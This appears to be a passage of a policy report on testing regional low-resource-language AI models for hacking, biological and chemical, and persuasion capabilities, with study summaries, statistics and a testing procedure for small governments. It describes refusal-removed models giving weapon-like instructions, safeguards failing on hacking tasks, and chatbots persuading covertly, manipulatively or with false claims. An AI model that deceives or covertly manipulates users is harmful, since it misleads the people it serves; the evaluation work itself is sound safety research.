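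The finding that extra tokens don't help is also out of date for strong models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by UK AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that models released since November 2025 can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. For about 8% of UK AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost around $4,000.

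A fixed token budget is also worth less in languages that a model's tokenizer splits finely, as SEA-LION's does with Khmer, Lao and Tamil. The effect on a hacking agent depends on how much of its work is in that language:

tokens needed, relative to English = (1 − w) + w × t

Here w is the share of tokens in an English run that are ordinary language, and t is how many times more tokens the same text needs in the other language. If w is 40% and t is 5 (both made-up figures), the agent needs 2.6 times as many tokens, so a budget of 2.5 million would be equivalent to about 960,000 in English. That would hardly have mattered for Models E and F, which gained little after the first million. A model that improves with every doubling of the budget would lose the gains from more than one doubling.

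The penalty disappears if the model reasons in English anyway. Vij and colleagues report that one model in the second exercise answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English. A regional model trained to answer in Telugu may not do this, so testers should check which language it reasons in before they set the limit.

### Which results carry over to a regional model?

A high score on English hacking tasks carries over completely, because a user who doesn't speak English can translate the instructions.

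If a regional model was made by continued pretraining of a model that scored high on cyber evaluations, evaluators should assume that it can hack too, unless tests show that it has lost the skill. A low score for the parent model is weaker evidence that the regional model can't hack. Further training on Tamil newspapers is unlikely to add the skill, but later training in code or tool use, like that of Jais 3, might.

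Open parent models are also improving quickly. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open model it tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the best closed models in June 2026, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, then did better than GLM-5.2 and had safeguards that didn't block hacking tasks. If the gap is still four to seven months, a regional model built in December 2026 on the best open model could start with the hacking skill that the best closed models had between May and August. UK AISI warns that open models may not repeat the closed models' recent jumps. Many regional models also use smaller parents.

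A low English score for the regional model itself needs the most checking. Testers should begin with harmless tasks that use the same tools as the hacking tasks, such as finding a file or repairing a short program, and give the instructions in both English and the model's main language. If the model can't do these, its hacking score is a poor measure of what it knows. If it does much better in its main language, testers should use that language for the hacking tasks too.

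They should then read the failed attempts and record how each one ended:

| How the attempt ended | Likely meaning | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Most tool calls had errors | The model doesn't know the format | Simplify the format or add examples |
| The agent gave up early | It may have stopped short of its ability | Remove the option to give up and allow more attempts |
| It ran out of tokens while making progress | The budget was too small | Raise the limit until the score levels off |
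| It ran out of tokens while repeating itself | It was probably out of ideas | Try other prompts and a lower temperature |
| A file or connection was missing | The test was broken | Repair the task and run it again |

Model E's average InterCode score fell by about 39% when testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. (The report's summary mistakenly swaps the two models.) The best temperature for an English-centred model may therefore be a poor one for a regional model.

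The last check is to run some of the hacking tasks with the instructions in the model's main language and everything else unchanged, as Hofman and colleagues did. The instructions are short, so expert translation is affordable. If the model fails nearly all 40 Cybench tasks, twenty tasks that it solves at least occasionally in English would be more informative. If the score stays low in both languages after these repairs, even with a larger budget, that is good evidence that the model can't carry out such attacks by itself. It could still help a skilled hacker who does the planning. UK AISI notes that when a model stalls partway through a long attack, the cause may be weak planning rather than too little knowledge of security.

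Flag tasks also leave out the parts of an attack that depend on local language. Attackers often get in by deceiving an employee, and once inside they may have to find the documents that matter. A regional model could be better than a stronger English-centred one at writing a believable message to a Khmer-speaking accountant or searching a ministry's files in Lao. An English score on Cybench doesn't measure either skill, so evaluators need separate local-language tasks for both.

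## Do biological and chemical evaluations carry over?

A virus behaves the same way in any laboratory, and scientists publish most research on viruses in English. A model that learned biology from English papers can use that knowledge in any language it handles well, and the same goes for chemistry. In this respect, both subjects resemble hacking. But a hacking agent can type its own commands, while a person trying to make a weapon has to obtain materials, do the work by hand and understand the model's instructions, which must be in a language they read. What that person can buy, and what they could find without the model, depends on where they live. These local conditions make biological and chemical evaluations more like evaluations of persuasion, where the audience and the issues are also local.

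### What a low score means on an exam

Xu and colleagues ran WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge, on Apertus 1.5 in only one language. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 56.9% and the smaller one 53.4%. With four options per question, a model that knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 56.9%. That score is too high to rule out hazardous knowledge. The published total combines biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it doesn't show which subject the model knows best.

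If a regional model scores near 25%, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have misread the English. A high score is also limited evidence of danger, because knowing how to do something is different from having the means to do it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the objection that reagents and equipment are the real constraint, but reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease it and that some kinds of knowledge help people work around it. How far either point holds will vary by country.

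The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, on practical laboratory problems such as working out why an experiment failed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent model that scored near the top, explains that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through a whole attack. The questions are hard even for specialists, and METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

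The VCT's format makes it very sensitive to language. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole question right 53% of the time. If slightly poor English reduces its accuracy on each statement to 80%, its score falls to 26%. A regional model could therefore get a very low score by misreading occasional words. Testers can check for this by also counting how many statements the model gets wrong on each question.

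Another 172 of the questions need images, so a text-only model can be tested on only 107. With that many questions, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Images also complicate translation, because a photograph with English labels still tests the model's English even when the question text has been translated. The Frontier Model Forum recommends including images in multilingual tests, such as images of laboratory notes in the target language.

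### What studies of novices have found

Exams and troubleshooting questions test the model by itself. Studies of novices measure uplift, which is a difference between two conditions:

uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

The newest large study of novices is Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for an attack in a fictional scenario. Those assigned to biology or chemistry had taken at least one relevant course but had no degree in the subject. One group planned with web search on the first day and revised its plans with an unreleased model on the second. Another group had only web search, and a third had the model from the start. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

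The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise. Neither the 139 people in biology nor the 137 in chemistry showed a material improvement, and biology gave the least cause for concern of the four fields. Only the radiological plans improved materially, and Amazon changed the model and its filters before wider release. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry, so good answers from a model evidently don't guarantee better plans from the people who use it.

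This is some reassurance about one model, but the strict rule didn't count smaller improvements. Participants with the model also seem to have had it instead of web search, while a real attacker would have both. Gupta and colleagues don't state the study's language, but it was almost certainly English, since the entry requirements mention Advanced Placement classes, which American high schools offer.

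*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, the 153-person trial that CSIS cites. Participants had to know enough English to follow written protocols. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the easier task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

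Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, more than any single model. Someone searching in Khmer would probably find far fewer videos on laboratory technique, though a demonstration can help viewers who don't understand the commentary.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans from November 2026, found that bad advice from the models partly explains the trial's result, which some observers had taken as proof that hands-on skill is the main barrier. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method at the computer before starting work. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as having requested the right materials. According to their notebooks, only 29 went on to use the right materials and method, and 12 of those succeeded. The mid-2025 models also handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models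 do, and the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes. Sensitivity to poor prompts matters for language too, because people who have to write in a second language will probably write more of them.

Novices gain much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices with only the web scored 5.1%, and experts without AI scored 22.2%. Across all the tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

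Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so a model's own score is a poor estimate of what its users can achieve. The resources available to people without models also mattered. On one virology design task, everyone received the key research paper, and the advantage of using a model disappeared. People scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues think this was because of the paper, although an omission in the instructions and some refusals by models also affected the task. A person who can't read English or doesn't find the paper wouldn't have that help.

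### How a weaker model can give more uplift

The TIME essay argued that a model can give more uplift to people whose web search results are poor. This can be true even if the model works less well in their language, as these invented figures show:

| Language | Succeed with web search only | Succeed with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Low-resource language | 20% | 45% | 25 points |

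If 1,000 people tried in each language, the model would add 250 successes in the low-resource language and 100 in English, where most of those who succeeded could have done so without it. An evaluator who looked only at success rates with the model would miss this and consider it less dangerous in the low-resource language, because the rate is 45% there and 60% in English.

The result depends heavily on what the comparison group can use. Suppose people working in the low-resource language can machine-translate English web pages, which raises their success rate without the model from 20% to 40%. The model's uplift then falls to 5 points, less than in English. Gupta and colleagues note that Meta's safety framework includes existing AI models in the baseline, along with textbooks and the internet. If people can already download a stronger model that works in their language, a new regional model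 may add nothing, however well it does on a test.

The Frontier Model Forum calls for baselines built from web searches and reference works in the target language. Testers should measure at least three baselines: search in that language, search with machine translation, and the best AI model already available. They can do this with harmless laboratory questions. The results don't depend on the model under test, so testers can reuse them for other regional models until search, translation or the available models improve.

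Evaluators need to choose tasks on which the baseline score is high enough to fall measurably. Novices with only the web scored 5.1% on the VCT in English, which is about what random guessing would give. Worse web search in Khmer could lower that score by at most 5.1 points. On the cell-growing task, where 55.3% succeeded without models, the baseline could fall much further.

A full comparison would also need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the invented English uplift at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 385 people in each group. Detecting the larger uplift in the other language would take only about 50 per group. But showing that uplift differs between the languages would take about 310 people in each of four groups, or roughly 1,250 in all. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, so few researchers could run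 such a study in a small language.

A low English result therefore calls for different checks depending on the test:

| Test | What a low English result suggests | What to check for a regional model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam | The model lacks the knowledge | Whether it does better on harmless biology and chemistry in its main language |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The model can't solve practical problems | How many statements it gets wrong per question, and how it does with and without images |
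| Study of novices | The model adds little to what English speakers can already find | What people can do without the model in its main language |

### Local materials and secret questions

Uplift also depends on access to materials. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an answer may look low-risk in a country that controls access to biological materials but give real help in one that doesn't. None of the three kinds of test measures this well. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and left obtaining materials out of the trial. By contrast, someone in a country with few laboratory suppliers may be unable to follow even excellent instructions. Graders therefore need to know what people can get locally.

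The Forum recommends graders who combine expertise in the weapon field with native command of the language, and such people are scarce. Even harmless work has this problem. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), a study of machine translation for health emergencies, skipped human evaluation for most of its languages because of the cost, and notes that evaluators for some of them would be hard to find. Gupta and colleagues used 12 technical experts for biology and another 12 for chemistry.

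American export controls, and similar rules elsewhere, can also restrict who may read test questions or the technical material behind them. A Khmer-speaking virologist might be the best person to check a translation but not be allowed to read the original. Each added language also creates more opportunities for a leak, because the questions may pass through translators, translation software and grading platforms that nobody has vetted for such material.

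Testers can avoid translating most of the sensitive questions by first measuring the effect of language on harmless ones. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, describes a suitable test called ProtocolQA, which has 82 questions about how to fix published laboratory protocols into which an error has been introduced. Testers need translations of the sensitive questions only if a regional model does clearly better on this test in Khmer than in English. Vetted experts would then translate a sample of them on computers without an internet connection.

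ProtocolQA is public, so the model may have seen the English answers, and testers should also write some new questions of the same kind. They should keep the English names of reagents and techniques where local scientists use them, since translating these names could make a question harder than the real task.

### The closest test so far

There appears to be no published test of dangerous biological capability in a low-resource language. Harmless biomedical tests have also been scarce outside English. *BioMistral* (2024), a paper on a medical language model, used machine translation to create tests in seven widely spoken languages. ROK-FORTRESS includes weapons tasks in Korean, which isn't a low-resource language.

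The closest evidence comes from manual tests that Xu and colleagues ran on Apertus 1.5 before its release. They used English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian as a low-resource language with a different alphabet, although it has far more text online than Khmer or Lao. They tested the models both as released and after editing them to remove refusals. They then asked for help that someone could use to make a weapon at home.

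The edited models produced instructions that looked realistic, but none were complete enough to follow, and none added anything to what was already on the web. The models refused less often in Serbian, but the team judged that this didn't change the overall result. As with the first version of Apertus, the team doesn't give scores for each language or say whether the web sources it used for comparison were in English.

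The tests also left out biological weapons, on the grounds that making them takes specialised equipment. Xu and colleagues consider such tests important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized open model like Apertus. The equipment argument is reasonable for an attacker working at home, but it doesn't cover someone who already has access to a laboratory.

A separate test of health advice suggests that language could affect results in biology. When users asked questions that assumed a harmful treatment was sound, the models consistently warned them in the four other languages but not in Serbian. The models may be less able to identify harmful treatments in Serbian, or they may identify them but fail to correct the user. Asking the models directly, in both Serbian and English, whether each treatment is safe would help distinguish these explanations.

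## Do persuasion evaluations carry over?

A persuasion test in one language measures a partly different capability from a test in another. To persuade people, a model has to write their language fluently, strike the right tone, know the local issues and understand what its readers already believe. A message written for British voters may address the wrong concerns for Khmer speakers, even after translation. In Javanese, speakers choose different words depending on the listener's age and status, so a model that uses the wrong ones could offend an older reader before it makes any argument.

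The fixed audience also changes how evaluators should combine scores. A hacker can use whichever language works best, so evaluators need the model's highest score in any language. A propagandist can't choose which language the audience reads. For persuasion, the quantity that matters is:

P(A) = max s(A, L, e), over all working languages L and elicitation methods e

A persuasion evaluation measures how far a model shifts a particular audience's views. The audience stays fixed even if the model drafts in English and other software translates the result. A high score with British participants therefore doesn't carry over to Khmer speakers the way a high hacking score does, and a low score doesn't rule out influence over them.

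### How researchers measure persuasion

The effect in a persuasion experiment is the average shift in views among people who talk to the model minus the average shift in a comparison group, usually measured on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement. If average agreement rises from 40 to 55 after a conversation with the model and from 40 to 42 in the comparison group, the effect is 15 − 2, or 13 points. Without the comparison group, researchers would attribute to the model changes that happen whenever people answer a question twice.

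The size of the effect depends on what the comparison group does. If its members chat about something unrelated, the effect includes all the persuasion due to the model's arguments. If they read a leaflet making the same case, it includes only how much more the model persuaded people than the leaflet did.

"Percentage points" can also be ambiguous, because some researchers report movement on the agreement scale and others report the change in the share of people on one side. If everyone moved from 45 to 55, the first measure would show 10 points and the second 100.

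Some experiments instead measure what people do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct quiz answers while a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong one. Participants chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, who earned bonuses for succeeding. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, participants chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. A quiz like this is fairly easy to adapt to another language because the right answers can stay the same, but it doesn't test persuasion about politics or values.

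### What happens when people agree to talk

The strongest results come from four experiments with 6,923 people, all fluent in English, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of the experiments, leading English-centred models and several groups of people argued for positions on British policy. The table shows how far each persuader shifted agreement with those positions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

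| Persuader | Shift on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

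Among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These participants had agreed to a conversation, but a propagandist's targets might not. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who presumably used it in English. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

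The hidden arguments moved support for a monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer attitude scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues stress that the subject rarely came up, and 40% of people given the persuasive version never saw it mentioned. But if the chatbot had no effect on that 40%, it moved the rest by only about 0.06 standard deviations. Rare exposure therefore explains only part of the difference, and the brevity of the mentions probably matters too.

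The result may not hold where people have fewer chatbots to choose from. Velez and colleagues argue that a chatbot risks losing users if it openly pushes a topic. If only one chatbot works well in Lao, its users have less reason to leave, so its developer could push a topic harder.

### How narrow the evidence is

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), combined 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, drawn from seven studies with 17,422 participants, most of them in the United States. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But about 76% of the variation in the results reflected real differences between the studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular test.

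Nearly half of the participants came from a single paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video. In the version with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chatbot wrote 281 words in a typical conversation, fewer than the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments wrote in one reply. The models and topics also differed, but the amount of text is a likely reason for the different results. If testers' choices can matter this much among English speakers, evaluators are unlikely to be able to predict an effect in Khmer from an English average.

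The average is also out of date, since the newest model in the meta-analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later studies have used stronger models but often tested people in the same country. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, asked Americans whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15. Few Swahili speakers would have any stake in the answer, even if the question were translated perfectly.

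### What changes with the country

An international team tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, more than 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part. The chats in Poland were presumably in Polish, which has plenty of digital text.

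In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points, Smithsonian Magazine reports. An evaluator who set a threshold of five points and had only the American results would have cleared a system that moved Polish voters by about ten points.

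The effect was just as large in Canada, where most people speak English, so language can't be the whole explanation. Americans may have had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the experiments, points out that participants in all three countries knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign.

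*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, which has many lower-resource languages. Participants gave their views on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and then either talked to the model or read cards that favoured one side. The team measured whether participants changed their minds and whether they took actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

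Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one region may not apply in another. But these comparisons pooled the experimental groups within each country. People in India may have been more or less willing to sign petitions whether or not they had talked to the model, and the policies also varied by country. The differences are a good reason to test locally, but they don't show whether the model is more persuasive in India.

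*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) reports the clearest experiment outside English, conducted entirely in Hebrew. Two hundred people answered five questions about Israeli policy, then discussed them on Telegram or read short written opinions. Their partner was either another person or a bot built on GPT-4, an English-centred model. People changed 19.2% of their answers after a live discussion with the bot and 23.6% after one with a person.

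Havin and Kleinman conclude that the bot and the human partners were about equally persuasive. But with 50 people in each group, the share of answers the bot changed could have been anywhere from about 12 percentage points lower than a person's to 3 points higher. The experiment also had no group that answered the questions twice without a conversation, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with persuasion. People changed their answers more often when their partner had disagreed with them, however, which suggests that the conversations had some effect.

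Hebrew has far more digital text than Khmer or Lao. There appear to be no published experiments of this kind in Hindi, Bengali, Swahili or Indonesian, and none that used a regional model in any language. The closest is the Apertus team's disinformation test, which didn't measure persuasion.

### How an English result could mislead

An English test could overstate the danger a regional model poses to speakers of its target language if the model still writes English best. If a model built for Khmer inherited fluent English from its parent, it might persuade British participants easily but sound stilted to Cambodians, just as Apertus's writing seemed odd to readers of the languages with the least text.

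However, if a reply's persuasiveness depends mostly on how many claims it makes, a model that writes awkward Khmer could still persuade readers by giving them many arguments. A tokenizer that splits Khmer into many small tokens would make long replies slower and more expensive to generate, but the model would probably still produce them much faster than a person could type them.

The opposite error is to falsely rule out a model that knows more about local affairs than about British ones. Persuasion depended heavily on facts in the election study, where the chatbot's effect fell by 78% in Poland and by more than half in Canada when the team stopped it from citing them. A regional model might have little to say about British housing policy but plenty about a land dispute in Java, and a test on British issues would miss this. Asking about Java in English wouldn't fully solve the problem, because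 even GPT-5.5 did worse on local questions in English.

An exam on local facts can't replace a persuasion test either, because a model can persuade people with made-up claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. How much participants felt their partner had lied was barely correlated (0.05) with how many of its claims were false. In all three election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

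A model that invents facts might, however, be less persuasive on village politics than on national policy. Few people can check a figure about national spending during a chat, but people might notice a false statement about their own town. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less). This possible difference is another reason to test the model on the issues a propagandist would use.

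The British experiments also covered only written conversation. Many people speak a language they rarely read, and a text-based test can't show how well a model would persuade them by voice.

### Writing with a model that is weaker in one language

A propagandist may use a model as a writing assistant instead of letting it talk directly to people. The danger then also depends on how much the writer relies on it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (*Mind the Gap!*, 2025) asked bilingual writers to produce fundraising advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund in English and Spanish. Their assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, an English-centred model that is worse at following instructions and writing persuasively in Spanish. One group of 16 wrote in English first, and another 16 wrote in Spanish first.

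Writers who began with the weaker Spanish assistant used the English one less afterward, even though it was better. They seem to have judged the assistant as a whole instead of separately in each language. The groups were small, and Spanish is a well-resourced language. The effect might be stronger with a model that writes poor Tamil, or weaker if the gap in quality is so obvious that people treat the assistant in each language as a separate tool.

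If the same writers try a regional model in two languages, a bad start in one could lower their results in the other, so evaluators should use separate groups or at least vary the order of the languages. Evaluators should also give participants enough practice to learn where the model is useful, because a determined propagandist has time to learn this.

The team then showed the advertisements to other people, who divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Advertisements from all the groups that had used the assistant raised similar amounts. The weaker Spanish assistant may not have made the advertisements worse, or the measure may have been too insensitive to detect the harm, since donations hardly depended on the advertisement. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1. A persuasion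 test in a new language should include something already known to work there, such as an appeal by an experienced local fundraiser. If that appeal also has no effect, a low score for the model is very weak evidence that it cannot persuade people.

Readers' beliefs about who wrote the advertisements also mattered. Participants were poor at telling AI-written advertisements from human ones, but Spanish-speaking women who thought an AI had written the one they saw gave considerably less. For other groups, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Local attitudes to AI could therefore change how persuasive the same text is.

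### Can a model stand in for the audience?

Biswas and colleagues chose Spanish partly because they could recruit bilingual writers online, which they say is very difficult for most other languages. Using language models as the audience would be cheaper, but the evidence for doing so is weak even in English. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) compared the arguments that convinced simulated people with those that human judges found convincing. Both groups favoured the same four qualities, but the human judges put more weight on factual knowledge. A simulated audience might therefore underrate factual knowledge, which is what makes AI persuasive.

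Simulated people also behave differently depending on the language. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) had models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. The models accepted fewer offers in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and their opening offers were much lower in Punjabi. The Punjabi results might reflect how Punjabi speakers bargain, or only how the models handle Punjabi. To find out, evaluators would need to watch Punjabi speakers play the game, which means recruiting the human participants that the simulation was meant to replace.

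The problem is worse in a language with very little text, because the simulated audience would have to be either a model that handles the language poorly or the regional model itself. The regional model may not detect its own awkward phrasing, and it may accept a false claim because it would have made the same mistake.

An LLM judge could instead read the messages and rate how manipulative they are. Even if it graded the language reliably, its ratings wouldn't show how well the messages change people's views or behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use manipulative tactics on policy questions, a judge found such tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or behaviour on policy, although the explicit instructions did help in some of the finance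 and health tests. The model also used more of these tactics with simulated people than with real ones.

Judges may be more useful for counting claims. An evaluator could ask a regional model to argue about ten local issues and have a judge count the distinct factual claims, with a native speaker checking a sample. A model that produces dozens of relevant claims in readable Khmer should then be tested with people. A low count is weaker evidence, because the link between claims and persuasion was found in English conversations about British policy.

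The test with people can be fairly small because it needs no English comparison. One group would talk to the model, another would chat with it about something neutral, and a third would talk to skilled local persuaders. Comparing the model with those persuaders would show how much it adds for a propagandist who could otherwise hire them. With an assumed standard deviation of 20 points in participants' final ratings, after adjusting for their first ratings, about 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Detecting a smaller difference would take more people.

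## How could a smaller state build the capacity to test these models?

Testing a regional model takes people who know the language, people who know virology or hacking, and someone to run the software. Few small governments employ all three. Before hiring or contracting anyone, a government should ask whether any test result would change its decisions, such as whether to publish the weights or use the model in a public service.

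### Is the model worth testing?

The main argument against testing is that anyone can already download a stronger model for free. If a small Khmer model is less capable in virology than an open model from China, an attacker gains nothing from it, and withholding it would protect nobody.

Open models know a great deal. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, gave 12 models from four companies 3,773 multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, of which 304 concerned specific hazards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, answered 79.3% of the hazard questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 78.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Only 39 of the hazard questions were about biology, so the results are weak evidence about that subject.

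A model adapted for a region also isn't necessarily better than a general one in that region's language. Cohere Labs Community's *NILEAGI-SUB*, a test of Swahili school questions, found that a strong general multilingual model could outscore one adapted for the region. The test covers only education and models of similar size, and even the best model missed about 45% of the questions.

A regional model may pose risks even when a stronger model is already available. It may know things from local sources that the stronger model never learned. It may also write more persuasively for local readers, and a high chemistry score doesn't show how persuasive a model is. A model inside a government service or a popular phone app also reaches people who would never install one themselves, so it could help many novices who in practice have no access to the stronger model.

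The argument also becomes less convincing each time someone uses it. If five developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that its model added little danger, even though the total increase is large.

The argument is strongest for hacking and general laboratory knowledge, where an attacker can use whichever model works best, and weakest for persuasion. A government can check it cheaply by giving the regional model and the strongest open models the same questions in the local language. If the regional model does clearly worse on all of them, the government has little reason to pay for expert tests of its hacking or biology skills, but the argument doesn't justify skipping this smaller test.

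For this comparison, the government should run the open models on computers it controls. Jin and colleagues accessed their models through commercial services, and three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns in conversations designed to draw out harmful content. A filter had probably removed the answers. Counting such blanks as wrong answers would overstate what the regional model adds.

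### A procedure that starts small

The easiest first step is for the government to ask the developer which base model and version it used, what text it added and whether it changed the tokenizer. The government can then look up the base model's results, since a high score for hacking probably carries over to the new model. If nobody has published results, it can start by testing the base model in English, because the existing tests need no translation. This step doesn't help with a model trained from scratch.

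The next step is a matched test that asks about 100 harmless questions in both English and the model's main language. The questions should cover ordinary biology, chemistry and computing, and include a few simple tasks that use tools. Double translation would cost about $1,800 at the rates assumed earlier. Even ten good questions can improve a forecast based on other languages, but directly measuring the performance gap between English and the main language requires more questions.

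Harmless questions are a reasonable substitute for hazardous ones at this stage. More than 90% of the questions that Jin and colleagues used were ordinary science, and the full set ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order as the hazard questions alone (a correlation of 0.93). However, most models scored lower on the hazard questions, by up to 7.3 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did almost equally well on both. A harmless test can therefore show which language or model to examine further, but not whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous knowledge.

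Testers should use the same settings in both languages. If the scores differ, testers should read the answers to rule out refusals, bad translations and scoring errors before drawing any conclusion.

Expert tests are much more expensive, so the government should decide in advance what would trigger them. Sensible triggers include:

- a base model with a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation
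- a score in either language that reaches a preset level once the tester allows for the margin of error
- a better score in the local language than the strongest open models get

The preset level should be well below the score at which the government would restrict the model, because a harmless test is only a rough guide. Persuasion needs a separate rule, since scores on science questions don't predict how persuasive a model is. If a large part of the public will use a model, that alone is a good reason to test how persuasive they find it.

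The last step is to publish the results in enough detail for others to judge them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language, type of harm and elicitation method, rather than as one combined score, and reporting how often graders disagreed. It also proposes a standard datasheet that describes the threat, the comparison group and the assumptions about local conditions, but keeps the sensitive questions private. A government should add the margin of error for each language and the exact version of the model, and repeat the matched test whenever the developer changes the base model.

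### A worked example

Suppose a regional model gets these results on 100 matched questions:

| | Right in English | Wrong in English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the local language | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong in the local language | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The model scores 50% in the local language and 38% in English. Because the questions are the same, the gap depends only on those that the model got right in one language and wrong in the other:

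difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

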